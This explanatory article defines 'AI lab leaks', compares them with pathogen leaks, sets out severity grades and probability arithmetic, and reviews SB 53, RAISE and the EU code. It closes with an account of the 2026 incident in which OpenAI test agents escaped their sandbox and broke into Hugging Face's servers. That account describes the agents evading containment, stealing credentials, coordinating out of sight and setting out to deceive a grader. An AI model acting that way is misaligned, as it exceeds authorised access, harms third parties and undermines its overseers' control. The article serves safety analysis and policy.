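# AI lab leaks as a catastrophic risk: defining them, grading their severity and estimating their probability

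## What the term AI lab leak means and where it comes from

An AI lab leak is an accident in which dangerous AI technology escapes its developer's control. The technology may be a running program that acts on computers the developer never meant it to reach, a copy of the files that make up an AI model, or the know-how needed to build one. The phrase comes from biology, where a lab leak is the accidental escape of a pathogen from a laboratory. Journalists applied it to AI in the summer of 2026, after programs being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

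The term "AI lab leak" has no settled definition. Some people use it to mean a costly break-in and others to mean the end of humanity, so an estimate of the risk means little unless its author says which event it covers.

### The biological sense

In *Marc Lipsitch on Playing Pandemic Roulette in the Lab*, an interview with Mounk, the Stanford epidemiologist described three risks of making a virus more dangerous in order to study it. The modified strain could infect a laboratory worker and spread beyond the building, someone could steal it, or the work could teach others how to make a dangerous virus themselves. Only the first is a lab leak in the ordinary sense. Specialists put accidents under "biosafety" and theft or deliberate release under "biosecurity", though GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that many precautions serve both purposes.

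Leaks of this kind have killed people. Janet Parker, the last person to die of smallpox, was a medical photographer who worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in 1978, and according to a Hoover Institution paper on biosecurity, the laboratory had been rushing to finish its research before it had to shut down. A year later, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Scientists were already worried about leaks in 1972, when colleagues talked the biochemist Paul Berg out of putting DNA from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, because the altered bacteria might get out, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.

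Most people now know the phrase "lab leak" from the argument over COVID-19. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, calls a laboratory origin "plausible, though unproven", and adds that if it is true, a research accident has already killed millions. Applying the phrase to AI brings that association with it.

### How the phrase passed to AI

Researchers applied the idea of a lab leak to AI before the term "AI lab leak" was in use. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) discussed the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak alongside Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster, in a chapter on accidents that organisations bring on themselves. They included the unintentional release of a dangerous AI system among the possible AI counterparts. They argued that because software is easy to copy, a leak or hack could quickly spread such a system beyond its developers'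 control, and that recalling it once it was public would be nearly impossible.

Another borrowed term is "gain of function", which in virology means giving an organism a new ability, usually by a genetic change. In the AI version, researchers deliberately train a system to be harmful so they can learn how harmful it could become, and may find it much worse than they expected.

This was an argument from analogy. The only AI accident the chapter describes at any length happened at OpenAI, and nothing left the company. Researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the training reward in their code, and a model meant to write uplifting text produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight.

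The Hugging Face break-in gave writers a concrete case for the analogy. In *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, Hadas Gold of CNN compared the break-in to an engineered virus escaping a biocontainment laboratory and turning up in a neighbouring facility. The exact phrase appears in August, in IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID*, which attributes it to unnamed "security researchers". This shows that the phrase was in use, but it is weak evidence of an established technical term, since who coined it and what they meant it to cover remain unclear. By the end of the month, the Washington Examiner opinion column *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) had drawn the same parallel for general readers.

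Other metaphors compete with "leak". The Economist's *Should AI labs … be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* draws instead on the law about keeping dangerous animals. Much of the press wrote of models "going rogue", but Fortune (2026) objected that if the public believes AI agents act autonomously, it will stop holding the companies responsible. "Leak" is somewhat better in this respect, because a leak is a failure of the container, which points to the responsibility of whoever built it.

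In an AI lab leak, the AI technology itself gets out, but in discussions of AI and biology "lab leak" often still means the escape of a virus. The physician Ashish Jha, quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme, and the article suggests that scientific advances may have made a lab leak more likely. Such a leak would be biological, even if AI helped to cause it.

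### Weights, agents, containment and loss of control

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes long and expensive training, but the result is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using the internet, over many steps. Typically, a program sends a model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model returns, and sends back the result. An agent can therefore act on distant computers while the model's weights stay on the developer's own machines. The developer can then stop the agent by shutting those machines down, but this no longer works if the weights have left them.

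*Containment* means the technical and organisational barriers that keep a system's actions or files inside a set boundary. The usual barrier for an agent under test is a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) explains that companies often remove a model's safety restrictions inside the sandbox to measure everything it can do, which makes the sandbox's security more important. Few sandboxes are fully sealed, because the software inside needs to fetch other software. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that companies may have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug into its network, rather than test in the cloud as they are used to doing.

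*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. The press tends to equate it with a leak. The Inquirer's *AI models' breakout from human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment* described the July incident as a system breaking free of human control. When Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) asked an expert whether models had now moved beyond human control, the expert gave the narrower answer that the incidents show even the leading companies cannot guarantee that their models behave as intended in every situation. This answer fits the facts better, since OpenAI and Hugging Face both noticed the intrusion and then worked together on the flaws behind it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so the term can cover a brief, local episode.

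A leak and a loss of control can each happen without the other. If an employee copies a model's weights to an unprotected server by mistake and a colleague deletes them an hour later, before anyone has downloaded them, that is a leak with no loss of control. People could also lose control without a leak, as in a story by Hendrycks and colleagues in which companies hand over one decision after another to AI systems until the economy depends on them and nobody can switch them off.

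### Three outcomes, and the chance of each

A leak is an event. How bad it turns out to be is a separate matter, and three broad outcomes need names.

A *recoverable disaster* is serious harm after which people regain control and society can eventually rebuild. For example, a leaked agent might spread through the computers of hospitals and power companies and disable them for weeks. Thousands of people might die, but engineers could wipe the machines and restore them from backups, and society could recover within ten years.

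In an *unrecoverable catastrophe*, people survive, but humanity never regains its freedom or prospects. For example, a small group could use the leaked weights of a very capable model to run surveillance and weapons so effectively that no one could ever remove the group from power.

*Extinction* is the death of all humans. This would happen, for example, if someone who wanted it used a leaked model to help design and spread several diseases that together left no survivors.

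The standard term *existential catastrophe* covers the last two together. Hendrycks and colleagues use it that way, counting a permanent dystopia as well as extinction, the most obvious case. A *global catastrophe* is harm on a world scale, whether or not recovery follows, and *Extinction of the human species* notes that authors set its threshold at different levels. Everyday talk blurs these distinctions. People in the industry share figures for "p(doom)", their personal guess at the probability that AI brings about a doomsday. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation, so two people who both say 10% may disagree a good deal.

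Nobody appears to have published a scheme that grades AI leaks specifically by these three outcomes. The closest is in a 2023 essay, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, which sorts catastrophes from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) into recoverable and unrecoverable ones. It puts extinction and permanent collapse in the same class, and it also covers catastrophes that don't start with a leak.

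Grading outcomes calls for a second kind of number. A *conditional probability* is the chance of one event given that another has happened. The usual notation for the chance of extinction given a leak is P(extinction | leak), and the rule that connects it to the rest is

P(leak and extinction) = P(leak) × P(extinction | leak).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a leak within ten years is 40% and that one leak scenario in 500 ends in extinction. The chance that both happen is then 0.4 × 0.002, or 0.08%. Both factors depend on how a leak is defined. An analyst who counts every minor sandbox breach as a leak will get a P(leak) close to 1 and a tiny P(extinction | leak). One who counts only the escape of a system able to do mass harm will get a lower P(leak) and a higher P(extinction | leak). Both analysts may be right, but P(leak) under one definition cannot be combined with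 P(extinction | leak) under the other.

The essay on AGI catastrophes shows how easily the numbers slip. Supposing that AGI arrives by 2070, its authors put the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control at 9.1%, and the chance of one that is also unrecoverable at 5.7%. They label the 5.7% as the probability of existential catastrophe *given* loss of control. It is really the chance that both things happen. The chance that a loss-of-control catastrophe, once it has occurred, proves unrecoverable is 5.7 divided by 9.1, about 63%. A reader who took the label at face value would be wrong by a factor of eleven. (The authors describe their inputs as best guesses, so the example is good for the arithmetic and not for much else.)

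Keeping the two factors apart is useful because different work lowers each one. Preventing accidents lowers P(leak), and stopping accidents from growing into catastrophes lowers the conditional probability of catastrophe given a leak. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that organisations should do both, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that complex systems will have accidents however careful their operators are.

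### How far the comparison with pathogens holds

The comparison with biological lab leaks is sound at its core. Both fields do dangerous work behind barriers, and the barriers fail for mundane reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak to a procedural failure and poor maintenance; the OpenAI sandbox failed because of a flaw in supporting software that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. The parallel with gain-of-function research also holds, except that a virologist adds a dangerous trait, while a company that switches off a model's restrictions for a test exposes abilities the model already had. In both cases, the most dangerous version exists inside the laboratory because someone wanted to study it.

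Leaked pathogens and leaked AI agents spread differently. According to IBTimes UK, a pathogen needs a host, a border and time, while an agent needs an open connection. An agent also needs computers to run on, and for a large model those are expensive machines whose owners can unplug them. Software is still easier to copy, because a copied set of weights always works just as the original does on suitable hardware, whereas living things are hard to engineer predictably. Wain-Hobson's *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* cites a recent experiment in which researchers built 285 AI-designed genomes of a virus that infects bacteria, and only 16 of them worked.

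The analogy with biological lab leaks can make an AI leak look milder than it is. A virus escapes passively, when a filter fails or a worker catches it, so biosafety engineers can plan around a short list of routes. An AI agent that is good at hacking can search for weaknesses in its own container, including ones its developers don't know about, and stronger models will presumably search better. Distance also offers less protection, because software can cross the world in seconds.

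The term can also exaggerate the danger, because it brings to mind a pandemic that kills millions, while the July incident was a computer intrusion. Leaked weights do no harm until someone runs them, whereas a dangerous pathogen does harm simply by reproducing in people. What an escaped agent does depends on its task and its abilities. Once defenders find the security hole an agent used, they can patch it within days, far faster than they could develop a vaccine.

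AI and virology differ most sharply in their rules. Gold wrote in July 2026 that biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict regulations against leaks, and that no such rules exist for AI agents. The virologist Angela Rasmussen satirizes this gap in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), which retells the year's AI incidents as if the escaped programs were viruses. One laboratory infects a competitor, another is unsure how many hosts its virus has reached, and both go on regulating themselves while they announce ever more dangerous creations. Rasmussen writes that her own field is subject to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international regulation, and that its members are not allowed to take catastrophic risks.

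Her point about AI is sound, but her picture of virology is more open to dispute, and she is defending her profession. Wain-Hobson observes that neither review boards nor the biological weapons convention stopped several American university laboratories from turning bird flu viruses into human ones. The United States government evidently thought the existing rules too weak, because in July 2026 it issued a new policy against "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, traces the policy to the fear that COVID-19 came out of a laboratory in China. Even potentially dangerous work now needs approval from an independent body, according to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026). The newsletter also complains that people use the term "dangerous gain of function" in wildly inconsistent ways, so virology's vocabulary appears unsettled half a century after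 Berg's experiment.

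## Writing a definition that settles cases

A usable definition of an AI lab leak should lead two people with the same facts to the same conclusion. "Dangerous AI technology escaped its developer's control" is too vague, because they could agree on every detail of a break-in and still disagree about whether anything had escaped or how dangerous it had to be. Five choices settle most of these disagreements. None has a single correct answer, so an analyst needs to write the choices down before counting events or estimating their probability.

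### What got out, and past which boundary

The narrowest definition counts only leaks of model weights. It offers a clear test, which is whether someone outside the lab holds a complete copy, and a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine. But it would leave out the Hugging Face break-in, in which running agents did the damage. Counting agents as well would include such cases, along with many brief episodes that end when the developer shuts a program down.

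It is harder to decide when know-how has leaked. The methods that gave one model its hacking ability could help a rival build another, but researchers publish, talk and change jobs all the time, and not every conversation is a leak. California's legislators faced a similar problem with SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes risks from information that a model gives out if people could already find it elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". The same test works for know-how, which counts as a leak only if the recipient could not have found it in public and could use it to build a dangerous system.

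It makes sense to count a case as a leak if agents, weights or know-how got out, and to record which of them did, because they leak at different rates and do harm in different ways.

The choice of boundary is less obvious, because AI companies put one barrier inside another. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox through a flaw in an internal service that fetches software. They then moved from machine to machine inside the company's research network until they reached one with internet access. If the boundary is the sandbox, the leak happened at the start of this sequence, but if it is the edge of the company's network, the leak happened at the end.

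Drawing the line at the sandbox gives the earliest warning, but it counts many small events that only the developer can see. A line around the company's own network is easier for outsiders to check, but AI companies also rent computers from cloud providers and give unfinished models to outside testers. Under that definition, a model running normally in a rented data centre has already leaked.

A better boundary encloses every person and system that the developer has authorised to hold or run the technology, including cloud hosts, contractors and outside testers. Similarly, under SB 53, a company does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. An escape from a tester's computers would then still be a leak of the developer's technology, whoever is to blame. In one real case, Meta disclosed that a configuration error during an external test had given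 one of its systems internet access, according to The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control*.

An agent also needs a limit on what it may act on, and its permission may cover only part of an event. During a test of Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, a researcher asked an early version to escape from a sealed-off system and get in touch once it was out. It did so, KQED reports, but it also built a route to the wider internet. The researcher's request covered the escape but not that route.

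Under this definition, an agent that gets out of a sandbox but stays inside the company's network has not leaked. "Near miss" is a good name for such an event. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, the term means that a serious incident could have happened but did not.

### Accident, danger and harm

A definition of leaks is hard to apply if it depends on the cause, which often comes to light late. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had broken in but not which model was behind it, until OpenAI identified its own models the following week. If the definition had depended on the culprit, nobody could have classified the event in the meantime. An analyst could still restrict leaks to mistakes, as biologists do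 when they separate biosafety from biosecurity, because "accident" is an awkward word for a theft and because past mistakes are a fair guide to future ones, while thieves choose their targets and adapt to defences.

Defining a leak by whether the developer meant the technology to leave avoids this difficulty. If it did not, containment has failed, and that failure is the accident, whether an employee uploaded a file by mistake, a spy copied it or an agent escaped on its own. If a company deliberately sends its agent to attack a rival, the event is an attack and not a leak. The EU code groups the causes of leaks in much the same way. Its definition of exfiltration, the removal of weights from secure storage, covers removal by "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor", and its definition of insider threats includes hostile staff, AI models and accidental leakage. The record of a leak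 should still include its cause, because thefts and mistakes call for different forecasts.

The definition also needs a threshold of danger, to exclude the escape of harmless software such as a spelling checker. Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation used in training. California and New York set the line at 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. Anyone with the training records can check such a number, but it is a poor measure of danger. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission chapter warned that the 10^25 line might soon cover hundreds of models, when they had written their rules for perhaps 5 to 15 companies. A computation threshold also doesn't distinguish between more and less dangerous versions of the same model. OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking requests before the July test, so the version that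 got out was more dangerous than the one its customers used.

The alternative is to ask what the technology can do in the form that escaped. This is closer to what people worry about but easier to dispute, because it relies on tests that the developer may have run badly or kept private. SB 53 sets a usable threshold for harm at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An analyst could call a technology dangerous if test results, or something it has already done, show that it could contribute materially to harm on that scale. The figures are arbitrary, but New York's legislators adopted them too, so using them makes comparison with official records easier.

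The remaining word, "major", could refer to the harm a leak did or to the harm it might have done. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) comes from a monitor that separates the two by sorting events into "incidents" and "hazards". Counting possible harm avoids treating a leak as safe when it did little damage only by luck. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) notes that the immediate consequences at Hugging Face were limited, but that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The drawback of counting possible harm is that people can imagine a worse outcome for almost any event.

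Whether the definition includes potential damage or only actual damage changes the number of major leaks a good deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 leaks happen in ten years, one does more than $1 billion of damage, and six others could have done so with worse luck. There is one major leak if only actual damage counts, and there are seven if potential damage counts too.

For forecasting, harm done is the better meaning, because someone has to decide at the end of the forecast period whether the event took place, and a death toll or repair bill is easier to establish than harm that could have happened. The six lucky cases still deserve their own label, such as "potentially major". To avoid applying that label too freely, the analyst should vary only the luck, meaning which system the agent happened to reach or how soon somebody noticed, and hold fixed the agent's abilities and the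 access it obtained.

Put together, these choices give the following definition. An AI lab leak is an event in which

1. a running agent, a usable copy of a model's weights, or non-public know-how sufficient to build a dangerous system
2. crosses the boundary of what its developer has authorised, meaning the people and systems that may hold or run it and, for an agent, the systems it may act on,
3. although the developer did not intend this, whoever or whatever caused it,
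4. and the technology, in the version that got out, could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
5. The leak is *major* if it leads to harm on that scale.

A leak of weights can become major years after the theft, when somebody uses the copy, so a forecast of major leaks needs a date for the harm as well as for the leak.

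### Khlaaf's objection

The definition does not mention an AI system's intentions, though most public argument about the July break-in did. In a post that Common Dreams quoted, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control", which she said lead to groupthink. In her view, people who use them cannot tell autonomy from a faulty reward function in a system working on "a task it was directed and given access to do". She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxes or the tools that developers give these systems.

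The known facts support much of this. OpenAI had told its models to score as well as possible on ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI system can carry out cyberattacks, and the models treated any obstacle to a higher score as another problem to solve. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* likewise describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. These accounts can be explained without assuming that the models rebelled.

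AFP's *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which evaluates AI models, as saying that the models "understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out" and did it anyway. He also thought that they escaped before they had any plan for using the internet. This doesn't quite fit the view that they were heading straight for the answers, though he explained it by saying that more freedom helps a system pursue whatever goal it has. His claim that the models "understood" is about their internal workings, which are much harder to check than where they went.

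A definition based on boundaries can leave this dispute open. An agent that crosses a line its developer drew has leaked, whether the cause was a badly designed reward, a misread instruction or something that deserves to be called a motive. The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk likewise counts as a leak, although anthrax has no motives. Khlaaf could be right about reward functions, and the July event would still be a leak under this definition.

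Only the phrase "given access" in her objection bears on the definition. If OpenAI had authorised its models to go onto the internet and into other companies' servers, nothing would have crossed the boundary. According to KQED, the company told them to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another firm. Motive matters again later in the analysis, because what a system is pursuing affects what it will do once it is out.

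Some people who use the term "loss of control" themselves support her complaint about it. Stix and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition. A bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would cover the July break-in. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude it. In aviation, the same phrase can describe an aircraft that departs from its intended flight path, without implying that the aircraft acted on its own intentions. So the term does not have to imply a rebellious machine, but a reader cannot tell from the words alone which event a writer means.

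### What the legal definitions would miss

Legislators wrote their definitions to decide when a company must plan for a danger or report an event, and they set a high threshold for reporting. One of the two main terms in SB 53 is "catastrophic risk", a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model (one above the 10^26 threshold) will contribute materially to harm on the scale of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evade "the control of its frontier developer or user". The definition therefore covers escape only when it could lead to harm on that scale.

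The other term, "critical safety incident", determines what a developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
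- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody got hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident under the statute. The escape of an agent that did $900 million of damage would not be one either, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The statute's list of incidents does not include stolen know-how. Its separate chapter on whistleblowers defines the term more broadly, to include a theft of weights from a model of any size if it leads to loss of property. But that definition only helps to settle which employees the chapter protects,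 and it creates no duty to report. The law also counts intangible property, so a court might one day have to decide whether a copied model is itself a loss.

The same gap left out the Hugging Face break-in. KQED reported that SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to notify the state, and gave as one reason that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation the company was running. But the law's only exclusion for tests is in the clause on deception, and it applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception itself, while OpenAI was measuring hacking. The simpler explanation for why OpenAI did not have to notify the state is that nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far less than $1 billion. Someone might still argue that the models had deceived OpenAI to escape, although exploiting an unknown software flaw is not obviously deception.

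New York's law is now almost a copy of California's. An earlier version of the RAISE Act used a separate concept of "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces that concept with California's two definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two laws define catastrophic risk the same way.

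RAISE therefore fails to cover the same leaks and a few more. It applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, so a leak from one of their laboratories would not count. Its deadline is stricter, giving a developer 72 hours to report an incident after it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

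The EU code comes closer to a definition of a leak. Its signatories promise to report every "serious incident", a term defined in the EU's AI Act, and the code's deadlines show which events it is meant to cover. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It has five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", even if nobody was hurt. The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, and the duties apply throughout a model's life, including its development. An event like the July break-in would seem to qualify.

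The code also has gaps. It is voluntary and covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. A company need not report a near miss by itself, but should mention patterns of near misses when it reports something worse. Know-how counts only if it falls under "associated assets", a term that the definition of exfiltration includes but the glossary does not explain. It is also unclear whether the code covers an employee who publishes weights by mistake, since the employee had permission to handle them. The code mentions "accidental model leakage" in its definition of insider threats but not in its definition of exfiltration. The word "including" still leaves room to treat such a mistake as a breach.

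These gaps will affect anyone who tries to estimate how often leaks happen. California is due to publish annual anonymised summaries of the incidents it reviews from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. The totals will omit nearly every leak that injured nobody, even though they will look like counts of AI accidents.

### Hard cases

The table applies the five-part definition to five disputed kinds of event and sets the verdicts beside the legal ones.

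| Case | AI lab leak? | Reportable under SB 53 or RAISE? | Reportable under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company publishes a model's weights on purpose | No. The developer intended it. | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| A state steals the weights of a dangerous model | Yes, with theft as the cause | Only if death or injury results | Yes, within five days |
| A customer misuses a model through a paid service | No. The model stays inside its boundary. | Only if catastrophic harm results | Yes, if it leads to a serious breach or serious harm |
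| Meta's LLaMA weights spread online in 2023 | No. They crossed the boundary, but the model was not dangerous enough. | No. The model is below the threshold. | Probably not. The model is below the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk. |
| Testers give an agent internet access on purpose | No, unless it acts on systems they did not authorise | Only if death or injury results | Only if a serious breach or serious harm results |

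The definition does not count open publication as a leak, because a decision to publish has different causes and remedies from an accident. Better security, for example, does not stop a company from publishing its own weights. SB 53 and the EU code make a similar distinction when they require companies to secure "unreleased" weights. Many people will dislike this exclusion, since publishing weights that could help someone build a weapon gives everyone a copy, which may be worse than a theft by a single government. The probability of catastrophe from leaks therefore leaves out catastrophes from open publication, and an estimate of the total risk from uncontrolled copies has to add them.

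Theft by a state counts as a leak because the developer neither authorised nor intended it. Outsiders are least likely to hear about this kind of leak, because the thief has reason to keep it secret and the developer may never notice. The government might guard its copy better than the developer did, or it might remove the safety restrictions and use the model immediately. Both cases are leaks under the definition, and the difference between them matters when estimating what happens afterwards.

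Misuse through a paid service is not a leak, with two exceptions. The developer has let the customer send requests, and the model answers them from the developer's own computers, so nothing has got out even if the customer is breaking the terms of service and the law. The first exception is a customer who collects enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. If the imitation has the dangerous ability, know-how has leaked through the service. The second is an agent working for a customer that breaks into systems neither the customer nor the developer had authorised it to use. That agent has crossed the boundary, though it did so while deployed to a customer rather than from inside the lab.

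Whether the LLaMA leak counts as an escape depends on where the definition draws the boundary. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread too widely to be recalled. This was an escape if the boundary is permission, because the people who used the link had no authorisation, but not if the boundary is Meta's own network, because the files had already left it with Meta's permission. In July of the same year, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted its licence. That was a release rather than an escape, even though the weights also ended up on strangers' computers.

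LLaMA still fails the definition, because nobody showed that it could contribute materially to harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It was also small by the standards of the later laws. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.5 × 10^23 operations. The threshold in California and New York is about 180 times higher, and the EU's is about 18 times higher. The LLaMA leak is good evidence of how fast weights spread once they are out, but it is of little use for estimating how often dangerous ones escape. A similar leak of one of the most capable models of 2026 could well meet the definition.

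The last row of the table is the hardest to apply, because permission to use the internet is rarely permission to do anything there. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access and switched off some safety filters to see how they would behave under more demanding conditions. Some of the models then created fake identities and attempted actions associated with cyberattacks, according to The AZB. Going online was not a leak, since the testers had arranged it, but breaking into a stranger's server would have been one unless they had authorised that too. Classifying such a case therefore depends on whether the testers recorded, before the test began, which systems the agent could access. If they wrote only "internet access", two careful analysts could still disagree about whether a leak occurred.

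## Classifying the incidents of 2026

Most of the AI leaks that became public in 2026 were escapes by agents being tested. To classify them, an analyst must establish what each agent reached without permission, who noticed and when, what harm it did, and how the incident ended. The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented, because Hugging Face, the agent's developer and outside investigators each published an account.

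### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

These accounts give different dates for the attack because they cover different stages of it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service, between 11 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which runs from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The reconstruction starts before the break-in because it includes a first stage in which the agents went through other parties' computers to reach a launching point. The leak therefore began on 8 July, three days before the break-in.

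The figures also measure different things. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. The roughly 17,600 in Hugging Face's reconstruction are individual actions, not agents.

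About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public, but they ran it with its anti-hacking filters switched off. METR's numbers are estimates. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and caught those agents making mistakes. The investigators think their data covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

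METR also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Fortune had reported in July that they were looking for answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, but they had worked out how to produce a passing answer within hours of setting up the board. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they set out to deceive it. OpenAI had no such grader, and the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they had.

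The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They took passwords and other credentials, four private code repositories and some private test data, including a large file from a user's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The agents also stored stolen material in an account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name, and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. Modal said its own platform remained secure.

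Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, through monitoring that uses AI to sort through security alerts. It announced the break-in on 16 July and said it had detected it "earlier this week", so detection took five days at most. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff had to use an open-weight model instead.

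OpenAI took longer to detect the attack. Activity inside its own infrastructure set off an alarm on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had reached the internet. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials that its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face, which had by then reported the attack to the police (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

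By then the attack on Hugging Face was over. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI then blocked the test, cut its research systems' outside connections, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model. These measures ended the agents' continuing activity in OpenAI's own systems.

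OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points to several warning signs in the technical report. By 26 May, agents in training runs had found a way onto the internet, and some had created material on Hugging Face's site using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed. An internal team saw part of this around the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, agents generated so much traffic that the shared service crashed, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The investigators fixed the flaw responsible and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw.

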